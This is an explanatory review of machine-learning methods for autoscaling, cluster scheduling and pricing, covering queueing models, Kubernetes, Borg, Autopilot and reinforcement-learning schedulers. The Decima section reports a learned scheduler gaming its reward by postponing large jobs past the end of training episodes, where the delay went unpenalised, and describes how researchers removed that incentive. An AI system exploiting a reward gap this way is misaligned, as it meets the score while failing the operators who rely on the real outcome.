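# Machine-learning optimisation of compute allocation and pricing: how the methods work and how they fail

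## What an automatic optimiser of compute and prices consists of

An automatic optimiser of compute and prices is software that decides how much computing capacity a service gets, which machine runs which job, or what a customer pays, without a person approving each decision. It looks for choices that improve a score, such as dollars spent per request or revenue per day. Cloud operators, AI laboratories and online sellers use such software. The simplest kind is a fixed rule that adds a server when the existing ones are busy. More complex kinds learn from past data which choices improved the score, and some recent ones use a language model to write the rule.

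Much of the money at stake depends on utilisation, the share of available capacity in use, because a company pays for a machine whether or not the machine has work. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that raising utilisation by a few percentage points can save millions of dollars at the size of Google's fleet. But Google deliberately leaves significant capacity idle to absorb load spikes, machine failures and upgrades.

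### A service that rents GPUs

The example in this section is an invented service that answers requests with a language model. It rents graphics processors (GPUs) at $2 an hour each and sets its own price per request. Each GPU runs one copy of the service, called a replica, which can answer 10 requests a second. The rent is realistic: the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), put one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The rate of 10 requests a second is only a round number, and real rates vary with the length of prompts and answers.

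A replica that is busy for the whole hour answers 36,000 requests for $2, or about $0.056 per thousand. At 60% utilisation it answers 21,600 requests for the same $2, so a thousand requests cost about $0.093. If the service charges $0.08 per thousand, it loses money at 60% utilisation and makes money at 90%. The price also influences how many requests arrive, which changes utilisation and therefore the cost per request.

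On cost alone the service should run every replica flat out. Queues make that dangerous, because requests arrive irregularly and a replica cannot store up its idle moments for the next burst. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, one replica answers them at an average rate μ, and the mean time from arrival to answer is 1/(μ − λ). As λ approaches μ, this time grows without bound. Several replicas that draw on one queue do better, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *inference-fleet-sim*, a planning tool for GPU fleets, start from the standard Erlang-C formula for the probability of that event. For c replicas, with a = λ/μ and utilisation ρ = a/c, it is

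P(wait) = A / (S + A), where A = aᶜ / (c!(1 − ρ)) and S is the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to c − 1.

The mean wait is then P(wait)/(cμ − λ), to which each request adds its own 0.1 seconds of service. For the invented service these formulas give:

| Utilisation | Cost per 1,000 requests | Mean time to answer, one replica | Mean time to answer, ten replicas on one queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.093 | 0.25 s | 0.10 s |
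| 90% | $0.062 | 1 s | 0.17 s |
| 95% | $0.058 | 2 s | 0.27 s |
| 99% | $0.056 | 10 s | 1.06 s |

Raising utilisation from 60% to 90% cuts the cost by a third, and with ten replicas users barely notice the difference in speed. Raising it from 90% to 99% saves another 9% but makes the average response time about six times longer.

Suppose 60 requests arrive each second. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the minimum number of GPUs by dividing the arrival rate by the rate at which one GPU serves requests, then rounding up. Here the minimum is six, but six GPUs would run at exactly 100% utilisation, and under random arrivals the queue would never stabilise. A sensible plan therefore uses more. Chen and colleagues cap planned utilisation at 85%. Seven GPUs would exceed that cap at 86%, so the plan needs eight, which run at 75% and cost $0.074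 per thousand requests.

A fleet with low average utilisation can still respond too slowly. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s at about 30% utilisation, and the fleet missed its target of beginning 99% of answers within one second. Some requests in the simulation, modelled on coding agents, ran for up to 300 seconds, and each held a slot in GPU memory the whole time while others queued behind it. Adding one GPU and a separate pool for long requests let the fleet meet its target and raised the cost by 4%. The workload was synthetic, so the results don't show how common this problem is in real fleets.

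### The decision loop

An autoscaler is software that responds to changing demand by adjusting the number of copies of a service, or the processor time and memory each copy may use. According to *Auto-scaling Approaches for Microservice Applications* (2025), most autoscalers repeat four stages, which are monitor, analyse, plan and execute (MAPE). *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) uses this loop as the framework for forecasting and learning.

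*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, by IBM researchers Ramani and Tantawi (2026), describes a working six-part loop similar to the invented service.

- **Telemetry** is the set of measurements that the optimiser reads. The IBM loop collects the arrival rate of requests, the average length of prompts and answers, the time until the first word-fragment (token) of an answer appears, and the gap between later tokens.
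- The **objective** is the quantity to make small or large, in this case the cost of the replicas.
- **Constraints** rule choices out. The main ones are service-level objectives (SLOs), performance targets such as 99% of requests answered within 200 milliseconds. The IBM loop has a target for each of its two latencies, and the stock of available GPUs sets a further limit.
- The **search method** produces candidates and picks one. With a single type of GPU the candidates are just numbers of replicas, and the loop takes the cheapest that meets both targets.
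- The **evaluator** scores a candidate. Ramani and Tantawi use a queueing model with three parameters: a fixed time per processing step, a computing time per token, and a memory-reading time per token. The loop refits all three to recent measurements in every cycle.
- The **action** changes the running system. The loop sends its decision to Kubernetes, the open-source software that most companies use to run services across many machines.

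In a test on a cluster of H100s, this loop missed a latency target in 7 of 127 control cycles while the load rose fourfold. Under the same load, a rule that provides just enough replicas to sustain the flow of tokens, with no latency target, used fewer replicas but missed in 27 of 128 cycles. The test covered only one cluster and one load pattern, and the comparison was uneven because only the loop had the latency targets as constraints. It does show how much the results depend on the objective and constraints an operator sets, even before the search method is considered.

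### Cost, feasibility and feedback

Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, give a general statement of such problems. They wrote it for language models that engineer computer systems, but it presupposes no particular kind of optimiser. Let I be the inputs, including telemetry and resource limits; A the set of possible actions; E the environment in which an action takes effect; and J the cost. The task is

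minimise J(E, a; I) over all a in A, subject to Feasible(E, a; I) being true.

For the GPU service, the action a is the number of replicas, J is $2 an hour times that number, and an action is feasible if the service meets its SLO. If the service also chooses its price, a becomes a pair of numbers, the replica count and the price, and J becomes the loss, so minimising J maximises profit. The action may also be a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what the optimiser observes, such as a formula that calculates the number of replicas from the load.

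The optimiser has no direct access to J or to Feasible, so it uses feedback F, the output of a test, a simulation or a measurement, in place of both. As Shen and colleagues point out, a candidate that scores well under F may still break a requirement or cost more once an operator deploys it. In the IBM loop, for example, predictions of the time to the first token had a median error of up to 5% in operation, so a prediction of 195 milliseconds against a target of 200 is weak evidence that the choice is feasible. The loop's model also assumes that requests arrive independently. Ramani and Tantawi note that real traffic is burstier, which makes the predictions too optimistic, and they advise operators to add a safety margin to cover the error.

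Choosing J involves a second substitution. The operator wants satisfied users at low cost, but a program can compute only a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for that outcome. For serving language models, a common proxy is goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every latency target. For batch work, it is often the mean time from a job's submission to its completion. Such scores work well for monitoring, but a strong search can find ways to improve the score without improving the outcome.

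### What a cluster scheduler does

Once the number of replicas is chosen, software called a scheduler decides which machines run them, and when. Google's scheduler is called Borg. As Verma and colleagues described it in 2015, Borg divides machines into cells, and the median cell has about 10,000 machines. Engineers submit jobs, each consisting of one or more tasks that run the same program, and state how much processor time and memory a task needs. Each job has a priority. Borg rejects a job immediately if its owner lacks the quota for it.

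Borg then works through the waiting tasks from high priority to low. For each task, a feasibility check finds machines that meet its requirements and have room, counting room that Borg could free by evicting less important tasks. A scoring step then picks one of them. The check corresponds to Feasible, and the score to a stand-in for J. A score that spreads tasks evenly leaves every machine some headroom for spikes, but may leave no machine with room for a large task. A score that packs tasks tightly keeps whole machines free, but makes any error in the stated needs more harmful. Google settled on a hybrid that tries to avoid stranded resources, such as free memory on a machine with no processor time left. It packed 3–5% better than tight packing. Google has since deployed a scheduling heuristic for Borg that an AI system wrote.

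Engineers tend to reserve more capacity than their tasks use, and the unused part is called slack. Borg re-estimates each task's needs every few seconds and lets work that tolerates interruption use the surplus. In a median cell, about 20% of the workload ran on this surplus.

### How fast a decision acts, and whether it can be undone

Placement is fast. A scheduling pass in Borg took under half a second, and the median task was running about 25 seconds after submission. To reverse a placement, Borg generally kills the task and puts it back in the queue, and any unsaved work is lost. Borg can also limit what a running task uses. It can throttle processor time and restore it later without lasting harm, but it generally cannot take memory back without killing the task.

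A new replica helps only once it has started. An autoscaler that ignored replicas still starting up would request the same ones again in the next cycle, so the throughput rule in the IBM test counted them before adding more. Removing a replica is easy, but replacing it means waiting for another start-up.

Prices differ from all of these because a seller can change them instantly but customers respond slowly, and restoring the old price does not bring back a customer who has signed with a competitor. According to SemiAnalysis, providers of on-demand GPUs keep prices flat for long periods, then change them abruptly when utilisation is too low or at its maximum.

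### Offline search and online learning

When a decision is slow to show its effect or hard to reverse, a mistake on a live system can do a lot of damage. Offline search avoids this risk by testing candidates in a simulator or on recorded data. It is also fast. The tool of Chen and colleagues screens fleet designs with formulas in milliseconds, then simulates the best ones at under a second per 10,000 requests. But the results are only as reliable as the method used to evaluate the candidates. The troubled 24-GPU fleet passed the formula's check but failed in simulation, and even the simulation assumed that requests arrive randomly and independently.

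Online learning tests candidates on real users, so the feedback comes from the environment that matters, but each trial can lose money. An online learner must explore, which means trying options that look worse now in order to learn about them. The loss is usually measured as regret, the total shortfall compared with always having made the best choice. If the GPU service would earn $500 a day at its best price and earns $430 on a day when it tries another, that day adds $70 to its regret. The learner cannot compute its regret as it goes, because it does not yet know the best price.

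Google used a simulator and a live trial to answer different questions about Borg. Verma and colleagues compared packing policies by loading snapshots of 15 cells into a simulator that contained the production scheduling code, then removing machines until the workload no longer fitted, which they could not do to live cells. At one point the simulations occupied 200,000 processor cores. To find out how much reserved but unused capacity Borg could safely lend to other tasks, they changed the safety margin on one live cell. They ran it for a week at the normal setting, a week at an aggressive one and a week at a middle one, then returned it to normal. A snapshot could hardly have answered this question, because the risk depended on how much memory tasks would use later. Out-of-memory events rose slightly in the two experimental weeks, and Google adopted the middle setting for other cells. People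 ran this trial by hand, without a learning algorithm, and Borg's own rules limited the damage by allowing it to kill or throttle only lower-priority tasks when a machine ran short.

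## Scaling by threshold rules and demand forecasts

A threshold rule needs no model of the service and no past data, only a measurement and a target. Kubernetes comes with one, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which by default runs every 15 seconds. According to the project's documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it computes

desired replicas = current replicas × measured metric / target, rounded up.

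Suppose 10 replicas use 90% of the processor time reserved for them, and the target is 60%. The rule gives 10 × 90/60 = 15 replicas. Ten replicas at 90% do as much work as fifteen at 60%, so if the load stays the same and spreads evenly, a single adjustment reaches the target.

### What stabilises the Kubernetes rule

Because the rule rounds up, it would add an eleventh replica at a reading of 61%. To avoid reacting to such noise, the autoscaler has a tolerance band and does nothing while the measurement is within 10% of the target, which here means between 54% and 66%. Large services go without more replicas as a result. At a reading of 65%, the band withholds one extra replica from a service with 10 replicas and 42 from a service with 500. In version 1.33, Kubernetes (2025) added a setting that lets owners choose the tolerance for each service.

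A second safeguard, the stabilisation window, applies by default only to removals. The autoscaler uses the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes. If a burst raises the recommendation to 15 replicas and it then falls to 9, the service stays at 15 until the higher recommendation is five minutes old. Without the window, the autoscaler could remove replicas in a short lull and start the same number again moments later. It can add replicas without this wait, and every 15 seconds it can double their number or add four, whichever is more.

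When a replica reports no measurement, the autoscaler fills in a value that makes the scaling change smaller. It counts the replica as idle before adding capacity and as exactly on target before removing capacity.

Similar rules scale language models in production. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a small model that labels grammar concepts and runs on one to eight single-GPU machines. Amazon's autoscaler targets four requests in progress per machine, with a cooldown of 10 minutes for adding machines and 20 minutes for removing them. In a load test before launch, five machines handled the peak load and answered 99% of requests within 7.64 seconds.

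### Choosing the measurement for language models

A proportional rule works only if the metric rises and falls with the load. ByteDance found that GPU utilisation often doesn't. The company serves its large models in two stages on separate GPUs, with prefill processing the prompt and decoding generating the answer token by token. Decoding spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its GPUs look busy even under light load. If the Kubernetes rule used GPU utilisation, it would keep nearly all the replicas running through the night.

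*Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared eight metrics by replaying eight hours of traffic from a ByteDance chat service. Latency was a poor signal because it stayed almost flat as load grew, then shot up, so it gave no indication of how many replicas to add. A controller that added capacity in fixed steps whenever the time to the first token grew too long overshot and then kept correcting itself. Tokens generated per second tracked the load well. ByteDance now sets a target for tokens per second on each decode replica, applies a proportional rule, and scales the prefill and decode stages together in a fixed ratio. The best ratio of prefill to decode replicas ranged from 1:5 to 9:1, depending on the service.

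The system, HeteroScale, also removes replicas cautiously. It first stops sending them requests but keeps them running. If latency stays within its targets, it shuts them down. Otherwise, it immediately starts sending them requests again.

On one representative day, GPU utilisation was 26.6 percentage points higher in services with HeteroScale than in services without autoscaling, though the gap may partly reflect differences in the services' workloads. A before-and-after comparison of overall utilisation found a gain of 8.6 points. Both figures rely on GPU utilisation, which Li and colleagues had found insensitive to load on decode GPUs. Their estimate of hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours saved each day is more relevant to an operator.

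### Forecasting demand

A threshold rule adds a replica only after demand has risen, and the replica then takes time to start. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting a large language model replica at Microsoft takes about 10 minutes when a copy of the model is already in the region, and about two hours when it must come from another region. A lower threshold starts the replica earlier, but a brief burst of demand can then trigger an unneeded one.

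Their system, SageServe, forecasts the load instead. Every hour it fits ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its recent values and forecast errors, to the demand for each model in each region. It takes the highest load expected in the next hour, adds a buffer, and uses an optimisation program to find the cheapest changes to the number of replicas that cover it. Variants that make these changes gradually wait until memory use shows that load is moving in the predicted direction. One variant can also keep adding replicas beyond the plan if traffic in the last 20 minutes of the hour reaches five times the prediction. In a simulation that replayed production traffic, SageServe used up to 25% fewer GPU-hours while meeting its latency targets.

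Meta has a forecasting autoscaler in production. As Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling*, explain, it predicts each service's load for the next 30 minutes from the last four days, which amount to only 192 readings. It first separates the daily pattern and the trend from the remainder, then uses linear regression to predict how the remainder will change. The autoscaler provides capacity for

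forecast + α × σ,

where σ is the typical size of the model's errors on those four days and α is a safety factor that operators can set for each service. In an invented case with a forecast of 1,000 requests a second, σ = 40 and α = 3, it would provide for 1,120.

Meta's older models fitted a smooth polynomial curve to past load and extended it. The curve could not follow sudden spikes, so operators often added 20–30% to the prediction. In an offline test on nine services, the new method's average percentage error was 18.6% lower than the previous production model's. The new method also beat neural networks, which tended to overfit because there were so few readings. The system fits a new model for every prediction, over 900,000 times an hour, and Meta estimates that it saves 118,000 servers daily.

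Alibaba has also reported that a predictive autoscaler cut resource costs by more than 20%, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of 704 studies of scaling and resource management. Among the studies whose level of evidence could be determined, only 14.6% had support from production data or a deployment, so most of the published evidence for forecasting comes from outside production.

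### Autopilot: learning how much each task needs

The Kubernetes rule usually measures processor use as a share of what the owner reserved, so an error in the reservation leads to an error in the number of replicas. Google's Autopilot sets the reservation automatically. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) write in *Autopilot* that engineers who set reservations by hand reserve too much out of caution. They worry more that a task could be killed or throttled if its memory or processor limit is too low than about the charge for what they reserve.

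Autopilot starts from a usage record taken every second. For each five-minute window it builds a histogram, a count of how many readings fall into each of about 400 ranges. For memory it keeps only each task's peak in the window, because even a brief shortage can kill a task. Older histograms count for less. A reading of age τ has weight

w(τ) = 2^(−τ/h),

where h, the half-life, is 12 hours for processor time and 48 hours for memory. A reading from two days ago thus has half its original weight for memory and a sixteenth for processor time.

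The simpler of Autopilot's two methods, the moving-window recommender, takes a statistic from this record.

- For processor time, batch jobs get their average use, because they can tolerate throttling. Jobs that serve users get the 90th or 95th percentile.
- For memory, a job that can tolerate few kills gets the 98th percentile, and a job that can tolerate almost none gets its recent maximum.

The percentiles give more weight to readings at high load. Suppose a service has a load of 1 for nine minutes and 10 for one minute. The unweighted 90th percentile is 1, but more than half of the work arrives in the busy minute, so the weighted 90th percentile is 10. Autopilot then adds a margin of 10–15%, less for large limits, and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour. Kubernetes copied this approach in its equivalent tool, the vertical autoscaler.

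The second method, which Google calls the machine-learning recommender, adjusts the half-life and the margin to each job. It runs many small models, each with its own decay rate d and margin M. For every possible limit L, a model keeps two running costs:

over(L) = (1 − d) × previous over(L) + d × number of new readings above L

under(L) = (1 − d) × previous under(L) + d × number of new readings below L

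It picks the L that minimises

w₁ × over(L) + w₂ × under(L) + w₃ × (1 if L differs from the model's last choice, otherwise 0),

and adds M. The first term represents delayed users, and the second represents idle machines. The third discourages changes, which can force Borg to move tasks. The recommender then scores each model by the same three costs, applied to the limits the model would have set, with recent results counting most. It uses the model with the lowest score, after adding penalties for switching models and for changing the limit.

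Autopilot rarely needs to try out different limits, because past usage records show how almost any limit would have performed. The exception is a task that Borg killed for running out of memory, because its record ends when it was killed.

To compare the methods, Rzadca and colleagues sampled 5,000 jobs from each of four groups, nearly all of them long-running services. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard memory limit, but kills a task that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine runs short of memory. A job-day is one job observed for one day. The last column counts the job-days on which Borg killed at least five of the job's tasks or a seventh of them, whichever was more, because of memory.

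| Method of setting memory limits | Average slack | Job-days without a memory kill | Memory kills per task per day | Seriously affected job-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | about 98.7% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | over 99.5% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | over 99.5% | 0.013 | 98 |

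The machine-learning recommender left the least slack and had the fewest seriously affected days, but it caused more kills overall than the moving window. Google designed it to accept an occasional kill in jobs that can tolerate one.

These jobs were not randomly assigned to a method, and some may have kept manual limits because Autopilot handled them badly. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Job-days with a memory kill fell from 348 to 48. Nearly all these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits, which may explain part of the fall in kills. The sample also contains only successful migrations. The reduction in slack is harder to attribute to these factors because it was large and lasted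 through the second month.

Google needed more than good results to persuade engineers to use Autopilot. Its dashboards showed owners the limits Autopilot would have chosen for jobs still under manual control. Google tested new recommenders in simulations, then in dry runs, and then on a small share of users in one cluster. It later made Autopilot the default for new jobs and small existing ones, with advance notice and an opt-out. Teams could plug in their own scaling formulas, and within three months these formulas were used to manage 13% of the fleet's resources. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot made up over 48% of Google's usage.

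### Placing virtual machines by predicted lifetime

Forecasts can also help decide where work runs. Borg places the virtual machines (VMs) that cloud customers rent, and several VMs usually share one physical host. Google needs some hosts to be empty so that it can fit very large VMs, install updates and save power. One long-lived VM on the wrong host can keep it from emptying for weeks. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of Google's VMs last less than an hour, but the remaining 12% use 98% of the processor time.

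An earlier Microsoft method predicted each VM's lifetime only once, when the VM started, so even rare errors added up. If each VM predicted to be short-lived has a 1% chance of being long-lived, a host that has received 70 of them has a 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51% chance of holding at least one long-lived VM.

A single number is also a poor summary of a lifetime. VMs that look identical at the start may run for minutes or for weeks, and the average describes neither group. Google's researchers therefore modelled the whole distribution of lifetimes, which lets the scheduler update its estimate as a VM ages. If T is the total lifetime and u the age so far, the expected remaining time is

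E(T − u | T > u),

the average over only those VMs that survive past age u. Suppose that VMs of one type run for either a day or a week. One that is still running after two days must belong to the second group, and has five days left. In an example from Google's data, the expected lifetime at the start was 0.2 days. After a VM had run for one day it was expected to last another 4, and after seven days another 10.

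The production model takes the VM's age as an input and predicts how much longer the VM will run. Google built the model directly into Borg, where a prediction typically takes 9 microseconds, fast enough to repeat whenever the scheduler considers a host. The researchers designed three algorithms that use these predictions.

- **NILAS** prefers hosts that a new VM will not keep occupied for longer. It calculates how far the VM's predicted exit lies beyond the latest predicted exit on the host, and sorts the result into bands such as 0–30 minutes or 12–24 hours. A lower band is better. The score only breaks ties between hosts that Borg's more important criteria rank equally.
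- **LAVA** fills gaps on hosts that hold long-lived VMs with VMs expected to last at most about a tenth as long. If a host fails to empty by its deadline, LAVA moves it to a longer lifetime class.
- **LARS** decides the order in which to move VMs off a host that needs clearing. It moves the longest-lived first, so that some of the others finish before their turn.

Only NILAS has production results. In three trials that each split a pool's hosts in half, it raised the share of empty hosts by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Two trials on whole pools gave gains of 4.9 and 6.1 points, but with wide margins of error. The 95% interval for the first ran from 0.54 to 9.2 points. After Google deployed NILAS across the fleet for one family of VMs, the gain was about 4 points. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, equate one point with about 1% of a cluster's capacity.

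In simulation, LAVA improved on NILAS by only about 0.4 points. LARS reduced the number of moves by about 4.5%, but that simulation used the VMs' true lifetimes instead of predictions. Simulations also support the case for predicting again. NILAS gained more than the Microsoft method both with perfect initial predictions (9.5 points versus 7.5) and with Google's actual model (6.1 versus 5.0).

### Where forecasts break

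New services have no history to learn from. Under Autopilot, jobs in their first day had much more slack than older ones, and after two weeks they still had more than established services. First-day jobs that ran long enough to matter were also killed for running out of memory more often than established ones. Lifetime prediction has a similar weakness. Ling and colleagues found that their model needed retraining about once a month, because customers brought new kinds of work and changed how they used existing ones.

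Sudden shifts in demand cause trouble even for well-known services. Meta's safety buffer depends on σ, which reflects the errors of the last four days, so the buffer is small if a product launch follows a calm week. Meta also trims readings far from the recent average to keep faulty data out of the model, but the same filter would trim the first readings of a real surge. A larger buffer or a reactive fallback like SageServe's helps, but leaves machines idle. *BACC* (2026) proposes a different compromise, in which the autoscaler treats the SLO as a budget of permitted violations over a fixed period and becomes more cautious as the budget runs out. Delays and misread telemetry can also make a scaler oscillate.

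People also change their behaviour in response to limits. When a service slows down, some users give up and others resend their requests, so the limit alters the load. Autopilot's offline tests ignored this because they replayed recorded usage as if nobody would react to a different limit. Engineers adapt by leaving limits to Autopilot, which by 2020 managed 88% of Google's batch work, measured by processor use. Rzadca and colleagues suspect that engineers liked not having to specify limits at all. Automatic limits save effort, but an engineer who sets a limit by hand may know about a launch next week that usage records don't show.

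Automatic limits can also hide faults or expose them. If a program leaks memory, Autopilot raises the limit as usage climbs. This gives engineers time to roll back to an earlier version, but it also delays the crash that would have alerted them. Tight limits expose bugs that a generous reservation had concealed. One Google team whose job kept running out of memory blamed Autopilot for several weeks before it found the cause, a rare bug in its own code that wrote to the wrong part of memory.

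## Learning scheduling and scaling policies by reinforcement learning

With a threshold rule or a forecast, a person decides how a reading or prediction should change the number of replicas. Reinforcement learning leaves that decision to a program. The program tries actions, receives a score called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Researchers have applied the method to scheduling and scaling for over a decade and reported large gains. However, *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that operators do not use it in production at scale.

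### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The learner looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. For the invented GPU service, with one decision a minute, the parts could be:

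- **State:** the number of replicas running, the number still starting and the minutes until each is ready, the length of the queue, the arrival rate, and the time of day.
- **Action:** add a replica, remove one, or do nothing.
- **Reward:** $0.08 for every thousand requests answered on time in that minute, minus 3.3 cents of rent for each replica, including those still starting.
- **Discount:** γ = 0.99 per minute.

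The designer does not have to specify P, because the learner only needs to observe what happens after each action. But the next state must depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. This is why the state includes replicas that are still starting. Without them, two situations could look identical even though in one of them a new replica would be ready in a minute.

The discount determines how far ahead the learner plans. Suppose a new replica takes ten minutes to start, about as long as Microsoft reported for a large language model. It costs 33 cents before it answers any requests, then earns about 1.5 cents a minute after rent if it is always busy. It pays for itself after 23 busy minutes without discounting, or 28 with γ = 0.99 per minute. With γ = 0.9, income ten minutes away counts for only 35% of its value, and the replica never pays for itself, however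 long the demand lasts, so the learner would do better not to start it.

### DeepRM: learning to pack jobs

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early example called DeepRM. Its policy is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. A training method called policy gradient adjusts the network's parameters θ. It runs many simulated episodes, adds up the rewards that followed each decision to get a return vₜ, and subtracts a baseline bₜ, the average return at the same point in other runs with the same jobs. The update is

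θ ← θ + α Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (vₜ − bₜ),

where the sum covers all decisions, α sets the size of the change, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which θ must move to make action aₜ more likely. If two runs of the same jobs have returns of −10 and −14, the baseline is −12. The update makes the choices in the first run more likely and those in the second less likely.

DeepRM schedules jobs on a simulated cluster with two resources, such as processor time and memory. Its network takes a set of small images as input. One image per resource shows which jobs will occupy it over the next 20 time steps, and others show how much of each resource ten waiting jobs need and for how long. A counter gives the number of other jobs in the queue. DeepRM picks jobs one by one while simulated time stands still, so each choice has only 11 options, including "none". Choosing any subset of the ten jobs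 at once would mean 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options.

The goal was to keep average slowdown low, where slowdown is a job's time from arrival to completion divided by its running time. At each step, every unfinished job with running time T added a penalty of 1/T, so a two-step job added 0.5 for each step it stayed in the system and a ten-step job added 0.1.

When jobs demanded 130% of the cluster's capacity, DeepRM's average slowdown was 2.81, compared with 4.59 for the best heuristic, which balanced short jobs against tight packing. DeepRM's mean completion time, which its reward did not measure, was slightly longer than the heuristic's, at 17.55 steps versus 16.25. A second version, trained with completion time as the reward, reduced it to 15.08.

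The gain came from holding back long jobs, which DeepRM learned to do without being programmed to. In 23.4% of time steps at 110% load, it held back a job that would have fitted, almost always a long one. This left room for short jobs that had not yet arrived, but made long jobs wait longer. The test was easier than real scheduling because the jobs were synthetic, their needs were known on arrival, and the simulator treated the whole cluster as one machine.

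### Decima: jobs with dependent stages

Data-processing jobs usually have stages, some of which cannot start until others finish. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, a scheduler for such jobs on Spark, an open-source data-processing system. Decima decides which stage runs next and how many executors (Spark's worker processes) that stage's job may use.

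Decima represents a job as a graph. Each stage v starts with five numbers xᵥ: the tasks left, their average duration, the executors working on it, the executors available, and whether these already belong to the job. Decima then computes a longer description,

eᵥ = g(Σ f(eᵤ)) + xᵥ,

where the sum runs over the stages u that directly depend on v, and f and g are small neural networks. The calculation starts with the last stages and works backwards, so eᵥ takes account of all the work that is waiting for v. The same f and g serve every stage, so the method can handle a graph of any shape. Further summaries describe each whole job and the whole cluster. From these, Decima scores every stage that is ready to run and turns the scores into probabilities. The network has 12,736 parameters, a seventh of DeepRM's, and decides in under 15 milliseconds.

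The reward after each action is the negative of the number of unfinished jobs multiplied by the time since the last action. By Little's law, the average number of jobs in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one spends there, so keeping fewer jobs unfinished means finishing them sooner on average.

Random arrivals made training difficult, because a good decision can earn a low reward if a burst of large jobs follows it. Mao and colleagues therefore replayed each arrival sequence several times and compared only runs of the same sequence. They also kept early episodes short, since an untrained policy soon builds up a backlog it can never clear. When episodes ended at a predictable time, Decima learned to postpone large jobs until after the end, where the delay was not penalised. On a cluster that never stops, those jobs would have waited forever. Ending each episode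 at a random time removed the incentive to postpone them.

On a 25-machine Spark cluster running jobs from a standard set of database queries, Decima finished batches of 20 jobs 21% faster on average than the best heuristic, which the researchers had tuned separately for each experiment. When jobs arrived continuously, the average completion time was 29% lower, and in the busiest hours jobs finished about twice as fast. The researchers also trained Decima on the first half of a record of about 20,000 jobs from an Alibaba production cluster and tested it on the rest, but only in simulation. Its average completion time in that test was 32% lower than the best competitor's.

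### From the simulator to a live cluster

Learners like Decima need far more trials than a live system can provide. Decima trained for at least 50,000 iterations, and late in training an episode covered a few hundred job arrivals. At one arrival every 45 seconds, 200 arrivals take two and a half hours. Running 50,000 such episodes one after another on a live cluster would take about 14 years.

A simulator makes this possible, but the policy also adapts to the simulator's errors. Moving an executor to another job in Spark takes two to three seconds, and Mao and colleagues found that a simulator without this delay underestimated running times. A policy trained in such a simulator would move executors too often. The team modelled the delay and several other effects, and the remaining error in completion times averaged up to 9% when jobs shared the cluster. Contention, in which programs on the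 same hardware slow each other down, is harder to model. Khilji and colleagues note that the public simulators for this kind of research omit it, along with very short bursts of load and irregular scheduling delays.

If telemetry lags, the controller may receive the same high reading before and after its last action takes effect, and add capacity twice. The readings no longer describe the current state, so the Markov assumption fails. Including recent actions in the state representation helps, but only if training covers realistic delays.

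Workloads also drift from those used in training. Mao and colleagues tested this by training Decima at various arrival rates, then running it with a new job arriving every 45 seconds on average.

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Best tuned heuristic | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained at one job every 45 s | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained at one job every 75 s | 104.8 s |
| Decima, trained on a mix of rates | 82.3 s |
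| Decima, trained on a mix, with the current rate as an input | 76.6 s |

Training on a lighter load turned a 28% advantage into a 15% disadvantage. More varied training recovered part of the advantage, but all these averages had a large spread. Job sizes or types could change much more than this test allowed for.

### AWARE: learning while a rule stays in control

Qiu, Mao and colleagues (*AWARE*, 2023) tried to make reinforcement learning safe enough for autoscaling in production clouds. They first measured how an existing learned autoscaler, FIRM, can fail. Moving FIRM from one application to another cut its reward by 45.6% on average, and it needed about 230 episodes of retraining to recover. When trained from scratch, it missed service targets 56 times as often as the standard Kubernetes autoscalers in its first 100 episodes, and it took about 400 episodes to overtake them.

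AWARE reuses FIRM's learner. The state contains processor and memory limits, utilisation, changes in load, and how well the application meets its service target. An action sets the limits and the number of replicas. The reward combines utilisation with how well the service target is met, and the discount factor is 0.99.

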